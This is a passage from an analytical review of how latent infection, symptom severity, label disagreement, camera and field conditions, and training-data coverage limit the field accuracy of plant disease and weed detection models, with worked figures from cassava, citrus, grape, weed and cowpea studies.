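"Diseased" is ambiguous in a different way. The glossary of East-West Seed, a seed company, defines disease as the abnormal functioning of an organism. But a plant can carry a pathogen such as a virus for some time without showing symptoms, a state that IDtools, a collection of identification guides, calls latent infection. *Essential Plant Pathology, Second Edition* distinguishes two intervals after infection: the time until symptoms appear and the time until the pathogen produces material that can infect other plants. If the second interval is shorter, a plant can spread a disease while it still looks healthy.

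This distinction matters in practice for cassava because farmers grow new plants from stem cuttings. A farmer choosing stems needs to know which plants are infected, whether or not they look sick.

In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) measured how well experts can recognise infected cassava leaves by eye. Two experts, each with at least three years' experience of cassava viruses, picked two leaves at random from each of 75 plants of five varieties, one near the top and one near the bottom. They recorded whether they saw symptoms of mosaic disease or brown streak disease. A laboratory then tested the same leaves for the viruses using PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect.

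| Experts' judgement | Virus test | Plants, mosaic disease | Plants, brown streak disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Virus | 19 | 35 |
| No symptoms | No virus | 52 | 26 |
| No symptoms | Virus | 3 | 9 |
| Symptoms | No virus | 1 | 5 |

The experts' visual diagnoses matched the test on 71 of the 75 plants for mosaic disease (95%) and on 61 for brown streak (81%). With so few plants, the true figure for brown streak could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 89%. Agreement on mosaic disease was also higher partly because most plants did not have the virus, and answering "no" every time would have matched the test for 71% of them. Recall differs less between the diseases, since the experts caught 19 of 22 infected plants for mosaic (86%) and 35 of 44 for brown streak (80%).

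Of the 35 plants on which the experts saw no brown streak symptoms, 9 had the virus. That rate, about one in four, is the most useful number for a farmer choosing stems.

Mrisho and colleagues attribute most of the missed cases to latent brown streak infection, a term they use for plants with few or no symptoms. The counts don't show whether symptoms were absent or the experts overlooked them. Brown streak also tends to show weakly or not at all on upper leaves, so some of the nine plants may have had clear symptoms on leaves that nobody examined. At most nine plants, therefore, had latent infections in the strict sense of having no symptoms.

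The five plants with symptoms but no detectable virus are harder to explain. *Risk factors associated with cassava brown streak disease dissemination through seed pathways*, a survey in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, found the same mismatch in two of its field groups. The researchers suggest that brown streak symptoms are not specific to the virus. They add that the virus evolves quickly, while the test looks for known genetic sequences, so the test may miss new strains.

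The virus test also depends on a cut-off that someone had to choose, although "infected" is much closer to a fact of nature than "weed" is. For brown streak, the laboratory counted a plant as infected if a signal appeared after fewer than 36 rounds of copying. Each round roughly doubles the material, so a plant that needs one extra round started with about half as much virus.

Other surveys show that the share of symptomless plants carrying a virus varies widely. In *A method for generating virus-free cassava plants to combat viral disease epidemics*, 31 of 221 symptomless cassava plants (14%) carried at least one of the viruses tested for. *Distribution of Ugandan Passiflora Virus (Potyvirus passiflorafricanse)* (2026) found viruses in almost half of the symptomless passion fruit samples from Rwanda. A developer can't apply one standard correction for latent infection, because its frequency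 depends on the crop, the virus and how much disease is nearby.

*Cassava brown streak disease* (Tomlinson, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that the symptoms vary with the virus strain, the cassava variety, the growing conditions and the plant's age at infection. Some farmers don't learn that their crop is infected until they dig up rotten roots. Meanwhile, people have carried infected stems into districts that had been free of the disease.

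Leaves are an imperfect guide to the roots too. Tomlinson and colleagues mention a Tanzanian variety, Nachinyaya, that reportedly doesn't develop root rot when infected. The Congolese survey describes the reverse, plants whose leaves and stems recover while the roots continue to rot. Many farmers refused to let the survey's researchers uproot plants, and the researchers obtained root data from only 33 of 240 fields. Such refusals are one reason image collections seldom have labels based on the roots that farmers eventually harvest.

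Curated image sets make the problem easy to miss. PlantVillage's pathologists often knew which plants they had infected, but a collection meant to show clear examples would probably leave out infected leaves that look healthy. Excluding them makes cause and appearance match much better in the collection than in a field.

### Severity, look-alikes and mixtures

Severity would be hard to label even if every infection were visible. A leaf can be 1%, 8% or 30% dead, and there is no natural gap between "mild" and "severe". The edge of a single spot can be just as unclear. Barbedo argues that where a symptom fades into healthy tissue, there is no true outline for a program to find, and a small change in the program's settings can produce a very different outline.

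Trained people disagree about severity as well. Bock, Parker and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Assessment of Citrus Canker Foliar Symptoms*, asked 28 people, five of them experienced plant pathologists, to judge pictures of 200 citrus leaves, with bacterial canker on up to 37% of the leaf. They compared the estimates with measurements from image-analysis software using Lin's concordance coefficient,

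$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the measurements and the estimates, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances, and $s_{xy}$ is their covariance. The coefficient is 1 only when every estimate is exactly right. If the true areas average 5% with a standard deviation of 5 points, estimates that double the true area of every leaf would rank the leaves perfectly but have a coefficient of only 0.67.

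The 28 raters' coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 for the number of spots, but from 0.19 to 0.84 for the percentage of dead tissue. Most of the errors on lightly damaged leaves were overestimates, some as large as 600%, which would turn 1% dead tissue into 7%. A scheme that counts everything above 5% as severe would put that leaf in the wrong category. The pathologists did better than the novices, but the true dead area explained only 61% of the variation in their estimates, compared with 45% for the novices.

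Even a single rater can judge the same leaf differently the second time. In *Visual Rating and the Use of Image Analysis for Assessing Different Symptoms*, Bock, Parker and colleagues (2008) had three raters judge 210 citrus leaves twice. Each rater's two sets of estimates for dead tissue had a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the image analysis software's two sets.

These experiments give less support than they seem to for the view that appearance does not fix the categories. The software worked from pictures of the same leaves and got nearly the same answer each time, so the pictures did contain information about the dead area, but people estimated it poorly. The results do show that a severity label depends partly on who assigned it. In *Wheat Spike Blast Image Classification Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a single rater assigned the severity categories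 for all the pictures, and the researchers compared that rater with a second one on samples of 31 and 29. A network trained on such labels learns one person's boundary, so a test against another person's labels will count some of the disagreement between the two people as error by the network.

Different causes can also leave similar marks. *Deep learning networks-based tomato disease and pest detection* describes early blight, septoria leaf spot and bacterial spot as small brown lesions all over the leaf. The first two are fungal diseases, so a grower who confuses them with bacterial spot may choose the wrong treatment. A sharper photograph might still show differences between the lesions.

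Early infections are harder to tell apart. *A few-shot learning method for tobacco abnormality identification* (2024) notes that many tobacco diseases begin with the same symptom and look different only later. Barbedo thinks that some diagnoses need other information, such as which diseases occur in the area, and that some can be made reliably only in a laboratory.

Plants often have several disorders at once, which Barbedo considers arguably the hardest limitation to overcome. More than half of the tobacco pictures showed more than one disease. If each combination gets its own label, three diseases require seven labels and $n$ diseases require $2^n - 1$, so ten diseases would require 1,023. A network whose probabilities for single diseases must add up to 100% cannot correctly describe a leaf that has two of them.

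Part of this is bad category design. A developer can have the network make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each disease, which takes ten outputs instead of 1,023. But diseases can interact and change each other's symptoms, as Barbedo points out, so training may still require examples of the combinations.

Mixtures also trouble people who know the crop well. Mrisho and colleagues showed 170 pictures of cassava leaves to ten researchers trained in cassava pests and diseases. Only eight of the pictures showed two disorders, but these accounted for 37% of the researchers' mistakes, so they must have got most of the eight wrong. In most cases of brown streak with mite damage, researchers and agricultural advisers named one and missed the other. Mrisho and colleagues acknowledge that eight pictures are too few for a reliable error rate.

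### How much experts can see, and what is left over

One objection is that experts regularly sort plants by eye and usually get them right. Despite the mixtures, the trained researchers labelled 86% of the 170 cassava pictures correctly. According to *An expertized grapevine disease image database including five grape varieties*, field experts easily distinguish flavescence dorée, a serious grapevine disease, from other disorders that resemble it. This is difficult for computer models. Many earlier models were highly accurate, but they only had to tell vines with the disease from healthy ones.

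Experienced judges can also be very consistent. In *Accuracy, reliability, and timing of visual evaluations of decay in fresh-cut lettuce*, experienced raters had a concordance of 0.92 with each other and 0.96 with the reference score, compared with 0.80 and 0.90 for inexperienced raters. The label "weed" is also uncontroversial for many plants. WSSA's *Do you have a weed, noxious weed, invasive weed or “superweed”?* gives crabgrass, giant foxtail and common lambsquarters as examples, and few growers sow them. For these plants, recognising the species is nearly always enough to assign the label.

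This reply rules out the categories as the main cause of the largest losses. The accuracy of Mohanty and colleagues' network fell from 99% to 31% on pictures that were probably clear cases. If a network does far worse than experts on the same pictures, the pictures must contain information that it failed to use, and the fault lies in its training.

The reply is weaker for diagnosis from a single photograph, because experts in a field have more information. They know what the farmer sowed, and they can turn a leaf over or look at the rest of the plant. When Mrisho and colleagues' experts saw single-leaf pictures of plants they had diagnosed with brown streak in the field, they recognised the disease in only 74% of the pictures, because some of the leaves showed no symptoms. The experts who labelled the tobacco pictures also saw only leaves, and the researchers warn that some labels may be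 wrong because a diagnosis can depend on the underside of the leaf, the stem, the root or the leaf's position on the plant.

Some of the evidence for expert skill is also circular. The correct answers for the 170 cassava pictures were the consensus of ten experts from the same institute as the trained researchers. The 86% therefore measures how well one group of specialists agrees with another about symptoms, not how well either group identifies plants with a virus. Even the panel left four pictures without a proper diagnosis. The largest disagreements among the experienced and inexperienced lettuce raters were mostly around the middle of the scale, where a boundary between "acceptable" and "decayed" would probably fall.

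However, a network might detect slight changes in colour or texture that experts overlook, so the nine missed brown streak infections don't prove that photographs of those plants would contain no trace of the virus. Researchers could find out by photographing only symptomless plants, labelling them by virus test and checking whether a trained network beats chance on plants from fields not used in training.

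A network trained on experts' labels learns to reproduce their judgements, including the wrong ones. A network that copied the two experts perfectly on those 75 plants would have scored 100% for brown streak when tested against their labels. It would still have labelled 9 of the 44 infected plants as free of the disease, and a farmer relying on it could have planted stems from those 9.

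## Is the loss caused by the plants or by the pictures?

Latent infections limit what any camera can achieve, but most plant classifiers fall short of experts even on plants with visible symptoms. In most studies, the biology and the imaging changed at the same time, so the results don't show which caused the shortfall. *From laboratory to field* describes laboratory pictures as having a fixed background, stable light and obvious disease spots, so a network used in the field loses all three at once. Researchers still build image collections this way. For *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of radish, potato and pointed gourd diseases, local agronomists identified the diseased plots in advance, and the team cut specimens from those plots and photographed them under controlled light.

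A few field trials better separate the effect of the plants from that of the pictures. In two of them, experts sorted cassava plants or leaves by symptom severity before anyone used a phone camera on them, so severity varied while the camera stayed the same.

### Mild and pronounced symptoms under one camera

*A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis* (Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues, 2019) trained an object detector on 2,415 pictures of cassava leaves from experimental fields in Tanzania. Cassava experts chose the pictures with the most severe symptoms of each condition from a larger collection. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained on the clearest cases could recognise milder ones, which would help farmers catch a disease early.

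An expert then picked 120 leaves in a Tanzanian field, 40 each for mosaic disease, brown streak disease and damage from leaf-feeding green mites. For each condition, 20 leaves had mild symptoms and 20 had pronounced ones. To keep the imaging as consistent as they could, the team wiped water and dirt off the leaves, shaded them with an umbrella on sunny days, held the phone parallel to the leaf and, where possible, used one cassava variety per disease. Each leaf had about six leaflets, and the detector had to draw a box around each leaflet and label it.

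| Pictures | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training collection | 94.0% | 67.6% | 0.79 |
| Field photographs, pronounced symptoms | 91.9% | 39.3% | 0.54 |
| Field photographs, mild symptoms | 75.0% | 16.8% | 0.26 |

(The F1 scores are averages over the three conditions, so they differ slightly from what the other two columns would give.)

Recall fell much further than precision. On mild leaves, precision was still four fifths of its original value, while recall was down to a quarter. The decision threshold probably explains much of the difference, because the detector displayed a box only when it was at least 85% confident. A diseased leaflet might score 95% in a picture like the training ones but only 70% in the field, where it would get no box. That lowers recall but not precision. For a farmer, the app would usually be right when it marked a leaf,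 but it would miss most diseased leaves.

The detector did worst on mild mosaic disease. It found 68% of the mosaic leaflets in the held-out pictures, 34% of the pronounced ones in the field and 4.4% of the mild ones (about five of roughly 120). Mosaic disease distorts the leaf only when it is pronounced, so a network that recognises the disease mainly by distortion would often miss mild cases. Brown streak never distorts the leaf, and mites do so only when the damage is worse than any in this trial. Recall for these two fell less steeply between pronounced and mild leaves, from 33% to 21% for brown streak and from 52% to 25% for mites.

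Each of the three explanations has some support in the mosaic result. Missing examples have the most direct support, because Ramcharan and colleagues deliberately left mild symptoms out of the training pictures, and the errors were then concentrated in mild cases. Distortion is also a poor cue for mild mosaic. It is a real symptom, unlike the grey paper in PlantVillage, but it accompanies the disease only when the disease is pronounced. And when the network did box a mild mosaic leaflet, it often labelled it brown streak, a confusion that the team says cassava researchers also face in the field. To confirm that missing examples caused the errors, the team would have had to add mild leaves to the training set and repeat the test, and they note that labelling such leaves may require a virus test.

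PlantVillage Nuru, a phone app that grew out of this work, has a similar weakness. Its 2,756 training pictures included 860 of leaves without symptoms, but most of the diseased leaves showed clear symptoms. Mrisho and colleagues tested the app in the field on 15 plants for each condition, with six leaves per plant. Five plants had mild symptoms, five had intermediate symptoms, and five had unclear symptoms, which someone could mistake for another problem such as mineral deficiency. The table gives the number of leaves, out of 30, on which Nuru's diagnosis matched the experts' diagnosis of the plant.

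| Symptoms on the plant | Mosaic disease | Brown streak disease | Green mite damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 25 (83%) | 8 (27%) | 24 (80%) |
| Unclear | 17 (57%) | 7 (23%) | 19 (63%) |
| Mild | 11 (37%) | 4 (13%) | 7 (23%) |

For mites and brown streak, the table may overstate how much severity matters, because some leaves on the sick plants showed no symptoms. The experts recognised mite damage in photographs of only 76% of the leaves, so they saw none on about 22 of the 90. If all 22 came from the mildly affected plants, only eight leaves in that group showed any damage, and Nuru got seven leaves right. That assumption is extreme but consistent with the counts.

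Mosaic disease gives a cleaner comparison because the experts recognised it in every photograph. The symptoms were therefore visible, yet Nuru's score fell from 25 of 30 leaves to 11, with the same phone in the same trial. The 30 leaves in each group came from only five plants, though, so one unusual plant could change a score by up to 20 percentage points.

Nuru's 37% on mild mosaic looks far better than the 4.4% in the earlier trial, but part of the gap comes from the counting. Ramcharan and colleagues scored every leaflet. Nuru had ten seconds per leaf, and a single marked leaflet was apparently enough. A detector with a 4.4% chance on each of six independent leaflets would mark at least one of them on

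$$1 - (1 - 0.044)^6 = 24\%$$

of leaves.

### The same leaves through different cameras

Both teams also ran the opposite test, keeping the leaves the same and changing the imaging. Ramcharan and colleagues tried their detector on live phone video of the same 120 leaves. F1 fell from 0.54 on still photographs to 0.48 on video for pronounced symptoms, and from 0.26 to 0.25 for mild ones. These losses were small compared with the effect of severity, but they were uneven. On pronounced leaves, recall fell from 33% to 21% for brown streak and from 34% to 25% for mosaic, but rose from 52% to 57% for mites. The researchers suspect that motion blur and video compression erase the low-contrast pattern of brown streak. If so, the effect of a worse picture depends on which disease the plant has.

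Mrisho and colleagues photographed all 300 leaves from their field test, including 30 from healthy plants, and pointed Nuru at the photographs on a laptop screen. Accuracy fell from 59% to 52% for mosaic and from 56% to 40% for mites, stayed at 21% for brown streak, and rose from 90% to 97% for healthy plants. Counting every leaf equally, replacing living leaves with pictures on a laptop, which changes the light, sharpness and colours, lowered overall accuracy by about six points, from 50% to 44%. They report a rise from 49% to 53%, apparently because their field figure weights every leaf equally and their screen figure weights every condition equally.

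Changing the phone lowered the score far more. Mrisho and colleagues ran the 2018 version of Nuru on four phones, using the same 170 cassava pictures they showed to people. It scored 30% on a Samsung Galaxy 4, 34% on a Tecno Camon CM, 41% on an Infinix Hot 5 and 54% on a Huawei P10. The plants can't explain a 24-point gap between phones pointed at the same pictures. Chance or the way someone held the phone might explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. The field test by severity used the Huawei, the best of the four, so a farmer with the Samsung would probably have seen worse results than the table above shows.

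By June 2020 a newer version of the app scored between 62% and 68% on five phones. The average had risen from 40% to 65%, but only one phone, the Tecno Camon CM, was in both tests, so the two averages don't measure the software alone. The Tecno's score doubled from 34% to 68%, so newer cameras can't account for the whole rise. It had been 20 points behind the best phone in 2018 and tied for first in 2020, which means its camera was already good enough for a network that could process its images well. Sensitivity to imaging therefore depends partly on training, though the test doesn't show which change to the app made the difference.

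Nuru's intended users did worse than its 2020 version on the same pictures. Agricultural extension officers, who advise farmers, averaged 49% if they had training in cassava diseases and 32% if not. Trained farmers averaged 23% and untrained farmers 12%. Each group had only ten people, who saw one leaf at a time for 15 seconds each, so the test doesn't show who would do better while walking through a crop. The mix of pictures also affects how the scores should be read. Brown streak made up 69 of the 170, so answering "brown streak" every time would have scored 41%, one point above Nuru's 2018 average.

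The officers and Nuru also struggled with different conditions. In the field, Nuru did far worse on brown streak than on any other condition. For the officers, brown streak made up 41% of the pictures but only 30% of the mistakes, while mite damage made up 30% of the pictures and 45% of the mistakes. This is partly because trained officers tended to mistake mite damage for brown streak, which would also have raised their score on brown streak. Still, it is some evidence that Nuru's trouble with brown streak isn't only due to the symptoms being hard to see.

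A farmer who gets one picture in five right can't be expected to notice when the app is wrong, and using the app doesn't seem to improve the farmer's own accuracy quickly. In western Kenya, a training course raised extension officers' average score from 35% to 50%, but after two more weeks of practice with Nuru, it was still about 50%.

### A weeding robot in sunlight and a smart camera in orchards

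The closest thing to a pure imaging test is a study of a weeding robot in Nebraska. In *Targeted weed management of Palmer amaranth using robotics and deep learning (YOLOv7)*, Balabantaray, Behera and colleagues (2024) grew maize and Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing pigweed, in greenhouse tubs and pots. They took 660 phone photographs over 45 days and trained a detector on most of them. The detector found 93% of the weeds in the held-out photographs.

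They then grew a second batch in the greenhouse, carried the tubs outside when the plants were 30 days old, and lined them up on a concrete pavement in direct sun. A robot with a different camera and a spray nozzle passed over them three times. It sprayed 24, 21 and 22 of the 37 weeds, for an average recall of 60%, and 13 or 14 empty spots on each pass, for an average precision of 62%. It never sprayed the maize. (The published averages swap recall and precision.)

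The second batch contained the same species as the first, grown the same way, and its age was within the range of the training pictures, so growth stage can explain little of the loss. The light, the camera and the surroundings had changed. Balabantaray and colleagues lowered the decision threshold to 25% because it was much brighter outside. With a higher threshold, the robot would probably have missed even more weeds.

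The fall from 93% to 60% still doesn't measure the effect of imaging alone. The 60% counts weeds that the robot sprayed, so a badly aimed nozzle lowers it too. The sample was also small, with three passes over the same 37 plants, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 74%. The 93% is probably too high, since the held-out photographs must have shown many of the same plants as the training ones. The maize had also grown too tall for the robot to drive over, so the team trimmed it, which changed how the crop looked. But even a recall of 74% would mean a large loss for plants that had barely changed.

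In OPTIMA, a European Union project on reducing pesticide use, both the plants and the pictures changed between training and testing. In *A Smart Camera With Integrated Deep Learning Processing for Disease Detection*, Polder, Blok and colleagues trained detectors on pictures of disease symptoms taken in earlier years, with other cameras and under more controlled conditions. They tested the detectors on pictures taken in 2021 with a trolley-mounted camera in an Italian vineyard, a Spanish apple orchard and a French carrot field. They then trained the detectors further on other pictures from the 2021 campaign and tested them again on the original test pictures.

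| Disease | F1, earlier pictures only | F1, after adding 2021 pictures | Diseased leaves found, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downy mildew in grape | 0.35 | 0.66 | 47 and 61 of 105 |
| Apple scab | 0.06 | 0.45 | 6 and 60 of 134 |
| Leaf blight in carrot | 0.04 | 0.42 | 9 and 67 of 178 |

In the vineyard, most of the gain came from precision, as false detections fell from 118 to 18. A sprayer would have wasted fungicide on the falsely detected leaves, whereas the cassava app tended to miss disease.

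Polder and colleagues blame much of the initial failure on imaging, including the new camera, its distance from the crop, the direction of the sun, motion blur and leaves hiding one another. But copper sulphate sprayed on the apple trees that year had also left a reflective coating on the leaves, which none of the earlier apple pictures showed. The coating counts as a change in the plant, even though the problem it causes is glare.

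The loss in the carrot field is even harder to attribute to either the plants or the pictures. The lesions were very small and faint, and the detector received frames shrunk to 640 pixels across, each covering about 0.6 metres of crop. Each pixel spanned roughly a millimetre, so a 2 mm lesion would have been about two pixels wide. The same lesion would be easy to see in a close-up from a phone. The plant and the camera cause the loss together, because small lesions are a problem only at that distance and resolution.

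Polder and colleagues also used UMAP, a method that places similar pictures near each other on a map, and found that pictures from the three years fell into separate clusters. This confirms that the pictures differed, but not which difference lowered the F1 score. After the extra training, with camera, season and field matched, the detectors still missed 42% of the diseased leaves on grape, 55% on apple and 62% on carrot. Distribution shift can't be the main reason for those misses.

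Field pictures can be easier to classify than laboratory pictures. In *Disease Classification in Eggplant Using Pre-trained VGG16 and MSVM*, the classifier did better on leaves photographed in the field than in the laboratory, which surprised the researchers. One reason they give is that the laboratory lighting hid some symptoms.

### Insect, hail and herbicide damage

There is little evidence on damaged plants. The obvious experiment would be to train a network on intact plants and test it on the same plants before and after an injury, but there seem to be no published trials of this kind for insects, hail or herbicide. Most of the closest studies are about detecting the damage itself rather than recognising a plant or a disease despite it.

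*Quantifying leaf herbivory* compares ways of measuring how much of a leaf insects have eaten, using 24 plant species. The average estimate of missing area was about 20% from two standard image-analysis programs, 29% from people judging by eye, and 9.8% from a deep-learning tool. The tool returned no measurement for about a fifth of the species, most often when insects had eaten the edge of the leaf rather than making holes in the middle. A hole is still surrounded by leaf, but measuring a bitten edge requires estimating where the edge used to be. The 9.8% covers only the species the tool could measure, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. The result suggests that bitten edges could also cause errors in a network that identifies species partly by outline, but the study didn't test this.

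For diseases, the way people label pictures makes this question hard to answer. *FieldMaizeLeaf-8*, a set of maize pictures from fields in Bangladesh, has one category for damage by fall armyworm, a caterpillar, and others for diseases and nutrient shortages. Each leaf is labelled by its dominant symptom, so a leaf that is both eaten and blighted gets one label or the other. A good score on the set therefore wouldn't show whether caterpillar holes interfere with recognising blight. *Deep Learning Model for Classifying and Evaluating Soybean Leaf Disease Damage* reports a mAP of 92% for sorting soybean leaves into five damage classes, but overlapping leaves and varied backgrounds in real fields remained a problem.

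Dicamba, a herbicide that can drift onto neighbouring fields, makes soybean leaves curl into cups. Researchers at the University of Illinois used sensors to detect dicamba injury eight days after exposure, even at the lowest dose, and symptoms in all the treated fields were worse by day 29. Drift can therefore change how a crop looks for at least three weeks, and a camera sprayer could easily pass through in that time. We don't yet know whether a sprayer trained on flat soybean leaves would still recognise cupped ones as crop.

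Hail may be the most difficult case for a sprayer. It shreds the soybean leaves that shaded the ground, and Palmer amaranth can then come up between the damaged plants. The grower therefore needs to spray when the crop looks least like the sprayer's training pictures.

### How much each cause can explain

By the simplest calculation, severity accounts for about half of the cassava detector's loss. F1 fell by 0.53 in total: 0.25 between the held-out pictures and field leaves with pronounced symptoms, and 0.28 when only severity changed. Calculated the same way for each condition, severity's share of the loss is 36% for brown streak, 58% for mosaic and 62% for mites.

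These shares depend on the order of the changes, however. Let $a$ be the F1 score for pronounced symptoms in the original kind of picture (0.79), $b$ the score for pronounced symptoms in field photographs (0.54) and $d$ the score for mild symptoms in field photographs (0.26). Ramcharan and colleagues had no mild leaves photographed in the original way, so a fourth score, $c$, is missing. If the imaging changes first, severity costs $b - d$. If severity changes first, it costs $a - c$. A fair share is the average of the two:

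$$S = \frac{(a - c) + (b - d)}{2}$$

If the detector would have handled mild leaves well in the original kind of picture, $c$ is 0.79 and severity accounts for 0.14 of the 0.53, or 26%. If it would have done no better on them than it did in the field, $c$ is 0.26 and the share is 76%. The trial is compatible with any share between 26% and 76%.

The true biological share is probably in the upper part of that range, or above it, because the first step changed more than the imaging. The field leaves came from different plants, and experts had picked the training pictures for the most severe symptoms in a large collection, so even the "pronounced" leaves in the field may have been milder. The held-out pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the starting score of 0.79 is too high, and the first step includes a loss that neither the plants nor the camera caused.

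The other trials don't show what share of the loss each cause accounts for either, but they do show how large each effect can be. Nuru lost 47 points between intermediate and mild mosaic when the phone stayed the same, and 24 points between the best and worst phones when the pictures stayed the same. The robot's detector fell by about 30 points when nearly unchanged weeds were moved from a greenhouse into the sun. Symptom severity is therefore probably the larger cause for cassava apps, though the phone also has a substantial effect. Imaging explains most of the robot's loss, and OPTIMA's loss can't be divided between the two causes. The two causes need separate remedies, because a better camera wouldn't teach a network what mild mosaic looks like, and a thousand pictures of mild mosaic from one good phone might not help a farmer with a bad one.

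A trial could fully separate the effects of the plants and the pictures by testing them in every combination. Researchers would tag healthy and newly infected plants in several fields and photograph the same leaves every week or two as symptoms developed. On each visit, they would use every phone in both sun and shade within a few minutes, so that the plant had no time to change. They would train a network on one combination, such as severe symptoms photographed on one phone in shade, and test it on all the others, using only plants and fields absent from the training data. They would label the plants using a virus test and have trained experts judge the same pictures to show how much was visible in them. To measure the effect of damage, they would clip or spray half of the tagged plants and photograph all of them before and after, since uninjured plants also change with age.

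Going back to the same leaves for weeks and paying for the virus tests would be harder than taking enough pictures. Photographing one leaf on each of sixty plants, over six visits, with four phones and in two kinds of light, would take 2,880 pictures, not many more than the 2,415 that Ramcharan and colleagues used for training.

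## Does training on more fields, seasons and varieties close the gap?

If missing examples cause most of the loss, training on a wider range of fields, seasons and varieties should shrink it. Recent tests suggest that this helps mainly in the places the training pictures came from. Detectors still lose much of their accuracy in fields or years not covered in training, although adding a few labelled pictures from the new field sometimes restores nearly all of what was lost.

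### Seven weed collections, each tested on the others

*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) compares seven public collections of weed pictures from varied settings, including maize fields, cotton fields and gardens. The researchers trained a small version of YOLO26, a fast object detector, on each collection and tested it on all seven. To make the labels comparable, they merged all weed species into the single label "weed" and counted any box on a crop plant as an error.

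The detectors averaged an mAP50–95 of 0.603 on held-out pictures from their own collection and 0.148 on the other six, a drop of about three quarters. The 0.603 is probably a little high. The researchers split the pictures at random in five of the seven collections, so many test pictures must have come from the same fields as the training pictures.

The 0.148 is an average over 42 pairs of collections, and some pairs did far better. A detector trained on five weed species growing on fallow ground scored 0.562 on a collection of Palmer amaranth, and one trained on twelve cotton weeds scored 0.551. A detector trained on the Palmer amaranth collection itself scored 0.723. The fallow-ground and cotton collections both include Palmer amaranth, which probably explains much of why the first two detectors scored so well.

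It also helps explain why transfer often worked better in one direction than in the other. The training images for a twelve-species detector include Palmer amaranth, but those for a detector trained only on Palmer amaranth include none of the other eleven species, just as the weeding system's included no ragweed. The surroundings can have a similar effect. Pictures of fallow ground contain no crop, so training on them never penalizes a detector for marking maize, and in a maize field every box it draws on maize is an error.

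Part of the drop may come from how people drew the boxes. Suppose four weeds, each 10 cm across, grow in a square clump. One annotator draws a single 20 cm box around the clump, while another boxes each plant. A detector that learned to box each plant finds all four, but each of its boxes overlaps the clump box by only 25%, so scoring it against the clump box gives four false detections and one missed weed.

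A loosely drawn annotation lowers the score even when the extra margin would make little difference to a sprayer. If the detector draws a tight 10 cm box and the annotator left a margin of 1 cm on every side, the overlap is 100/144, or 69%. That meets only four of the ten overlap thresholds in mAP50–95, so a detector that found every plant with boxes like this would still score only 0.4.

The seven collections differ in labelling style. ACRE, from maize and bean fields, has about 57 labelled plants per picture, and the researchers made its boxes by enclosing outlines that other people had drawn. The cotton collection has fewer than two boxes per picture. The scores between collections are all mAP50–95, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from box style and how much from missed weeds. Merging the species into one "weed" label also hides the fact that "weed" meant one species in one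 collection and twelve in another.

Zdraveska and colleagues then trained a single detector on all seven collections. Its average score was 0.623, slightly above the 0.603 of the seven separate detectors. The score for Palmer amaranth rose from 0.723 to 0.765, the score for cotton weeds stayed at 0.89, and the ACRE score remained low at 0.324. One detector can therefore do about as well as seven in familiar settings. But it was trained on pictures from every collection in the test, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on a new collection. Researchers could find out by training on six collections and testing on the seventh, leaving out each collection in turn.

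### Varieties, places and seasons, one at a time

Weed collections differ from one another in species, place, season, camera and labelling all at once. Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits*, separated some of these differences. They photographed cowpea breeding lines at two Californian sites, Davis and Kearney, in 2022 and 2023, with camera rovers of the same design. They trained flower and pod detectors on data that left out some varieties, one site or one year. The table gives mAP50 on the omitted data, as a percentage.

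| New to the detector | Flowers | Pods |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.3 | 65.1 |
| Variety | 74.6 | 64.0 |
| Season | 65.7 and 64.5 | 51.6 and 50.2 |
| Place | 51.7 and 67.3 | 51.3 and 48.2 |
| Season and variety | 58.6 and 63.1 | 48.4 and 45.9 |
| Place and variety | 50.6 and 60.8 | 53.8 and 45.0 |

(Where there are two figures for season, the detector trained on 2022 comes before the one trained on 2023. For place, the detector trained at Davis comes before the one trained at Kearney.)

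New varieties alone lowered performance by less than two points. Kamangir and colleagues conclude that breeders with a limited labelling budget should photograph more places and years before adding more varieties. That seems right for this crop, but all the lines came from one breeding population with a shared set of parents, so each new line was related to those in the training pictures. An unrelated variety might lower performance more. New varieties also seemed to matter more in a new season, where flower detection fell from 65.7% to 58.6%, although each figure is uncertain by about five points.

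When the detector was tested on a new season at sites already in its training data, its score fell by 11 or 12 points for flowers and 14 or 15 for pods. Some of that drop may not be due to the season, because leaving out one of two years also removes a large share of the training pictures, which would probably lower the score by itself. The same objection applies to leaving out a site.

The drop in performance at a new site depended heavily on where the detector was trained. The detector trained at Davis lost 25 points on Kearney's flowers, while the one trained at Kearney lost only nine at Davis. Brightness, contrast and sharpness differed much more between sites than between years, so imaging probably explains part of the loss, even though the cameras were the same.

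In barley, by contrast, a new season lowered performance more than a new field did. For *BAWSeg*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) flew a drone over two commercial barley fields in Western Australia each year from 2020 to 2023 and trained a network to label each pixel as barley, ryegrass (the weed) or something else. They scored it by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure also used for boxes, here applied to the areas marked as weed or barley.

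| Training pictures | Test pictures | Weed IoU | Barley IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields, all years | Other parts of the same fields, all years | 0.635 | 0.847 |
| One field, all years | The other field, all years | 0.576 and 0.584 | 0.840 and 0.846 |
| Both fields, 2020–2022 | Both fields, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.832 |

The two fields lie less than 2 km apart, and the detector tested on one had been trained on images taken in the other over the same four years. This was therefore a much smaller move than the one from Davis to Kearney, which may be why the results differ on whether place or season matters more. Neither study tests a new place and a new season together, which is what growers face when they buy a machine.

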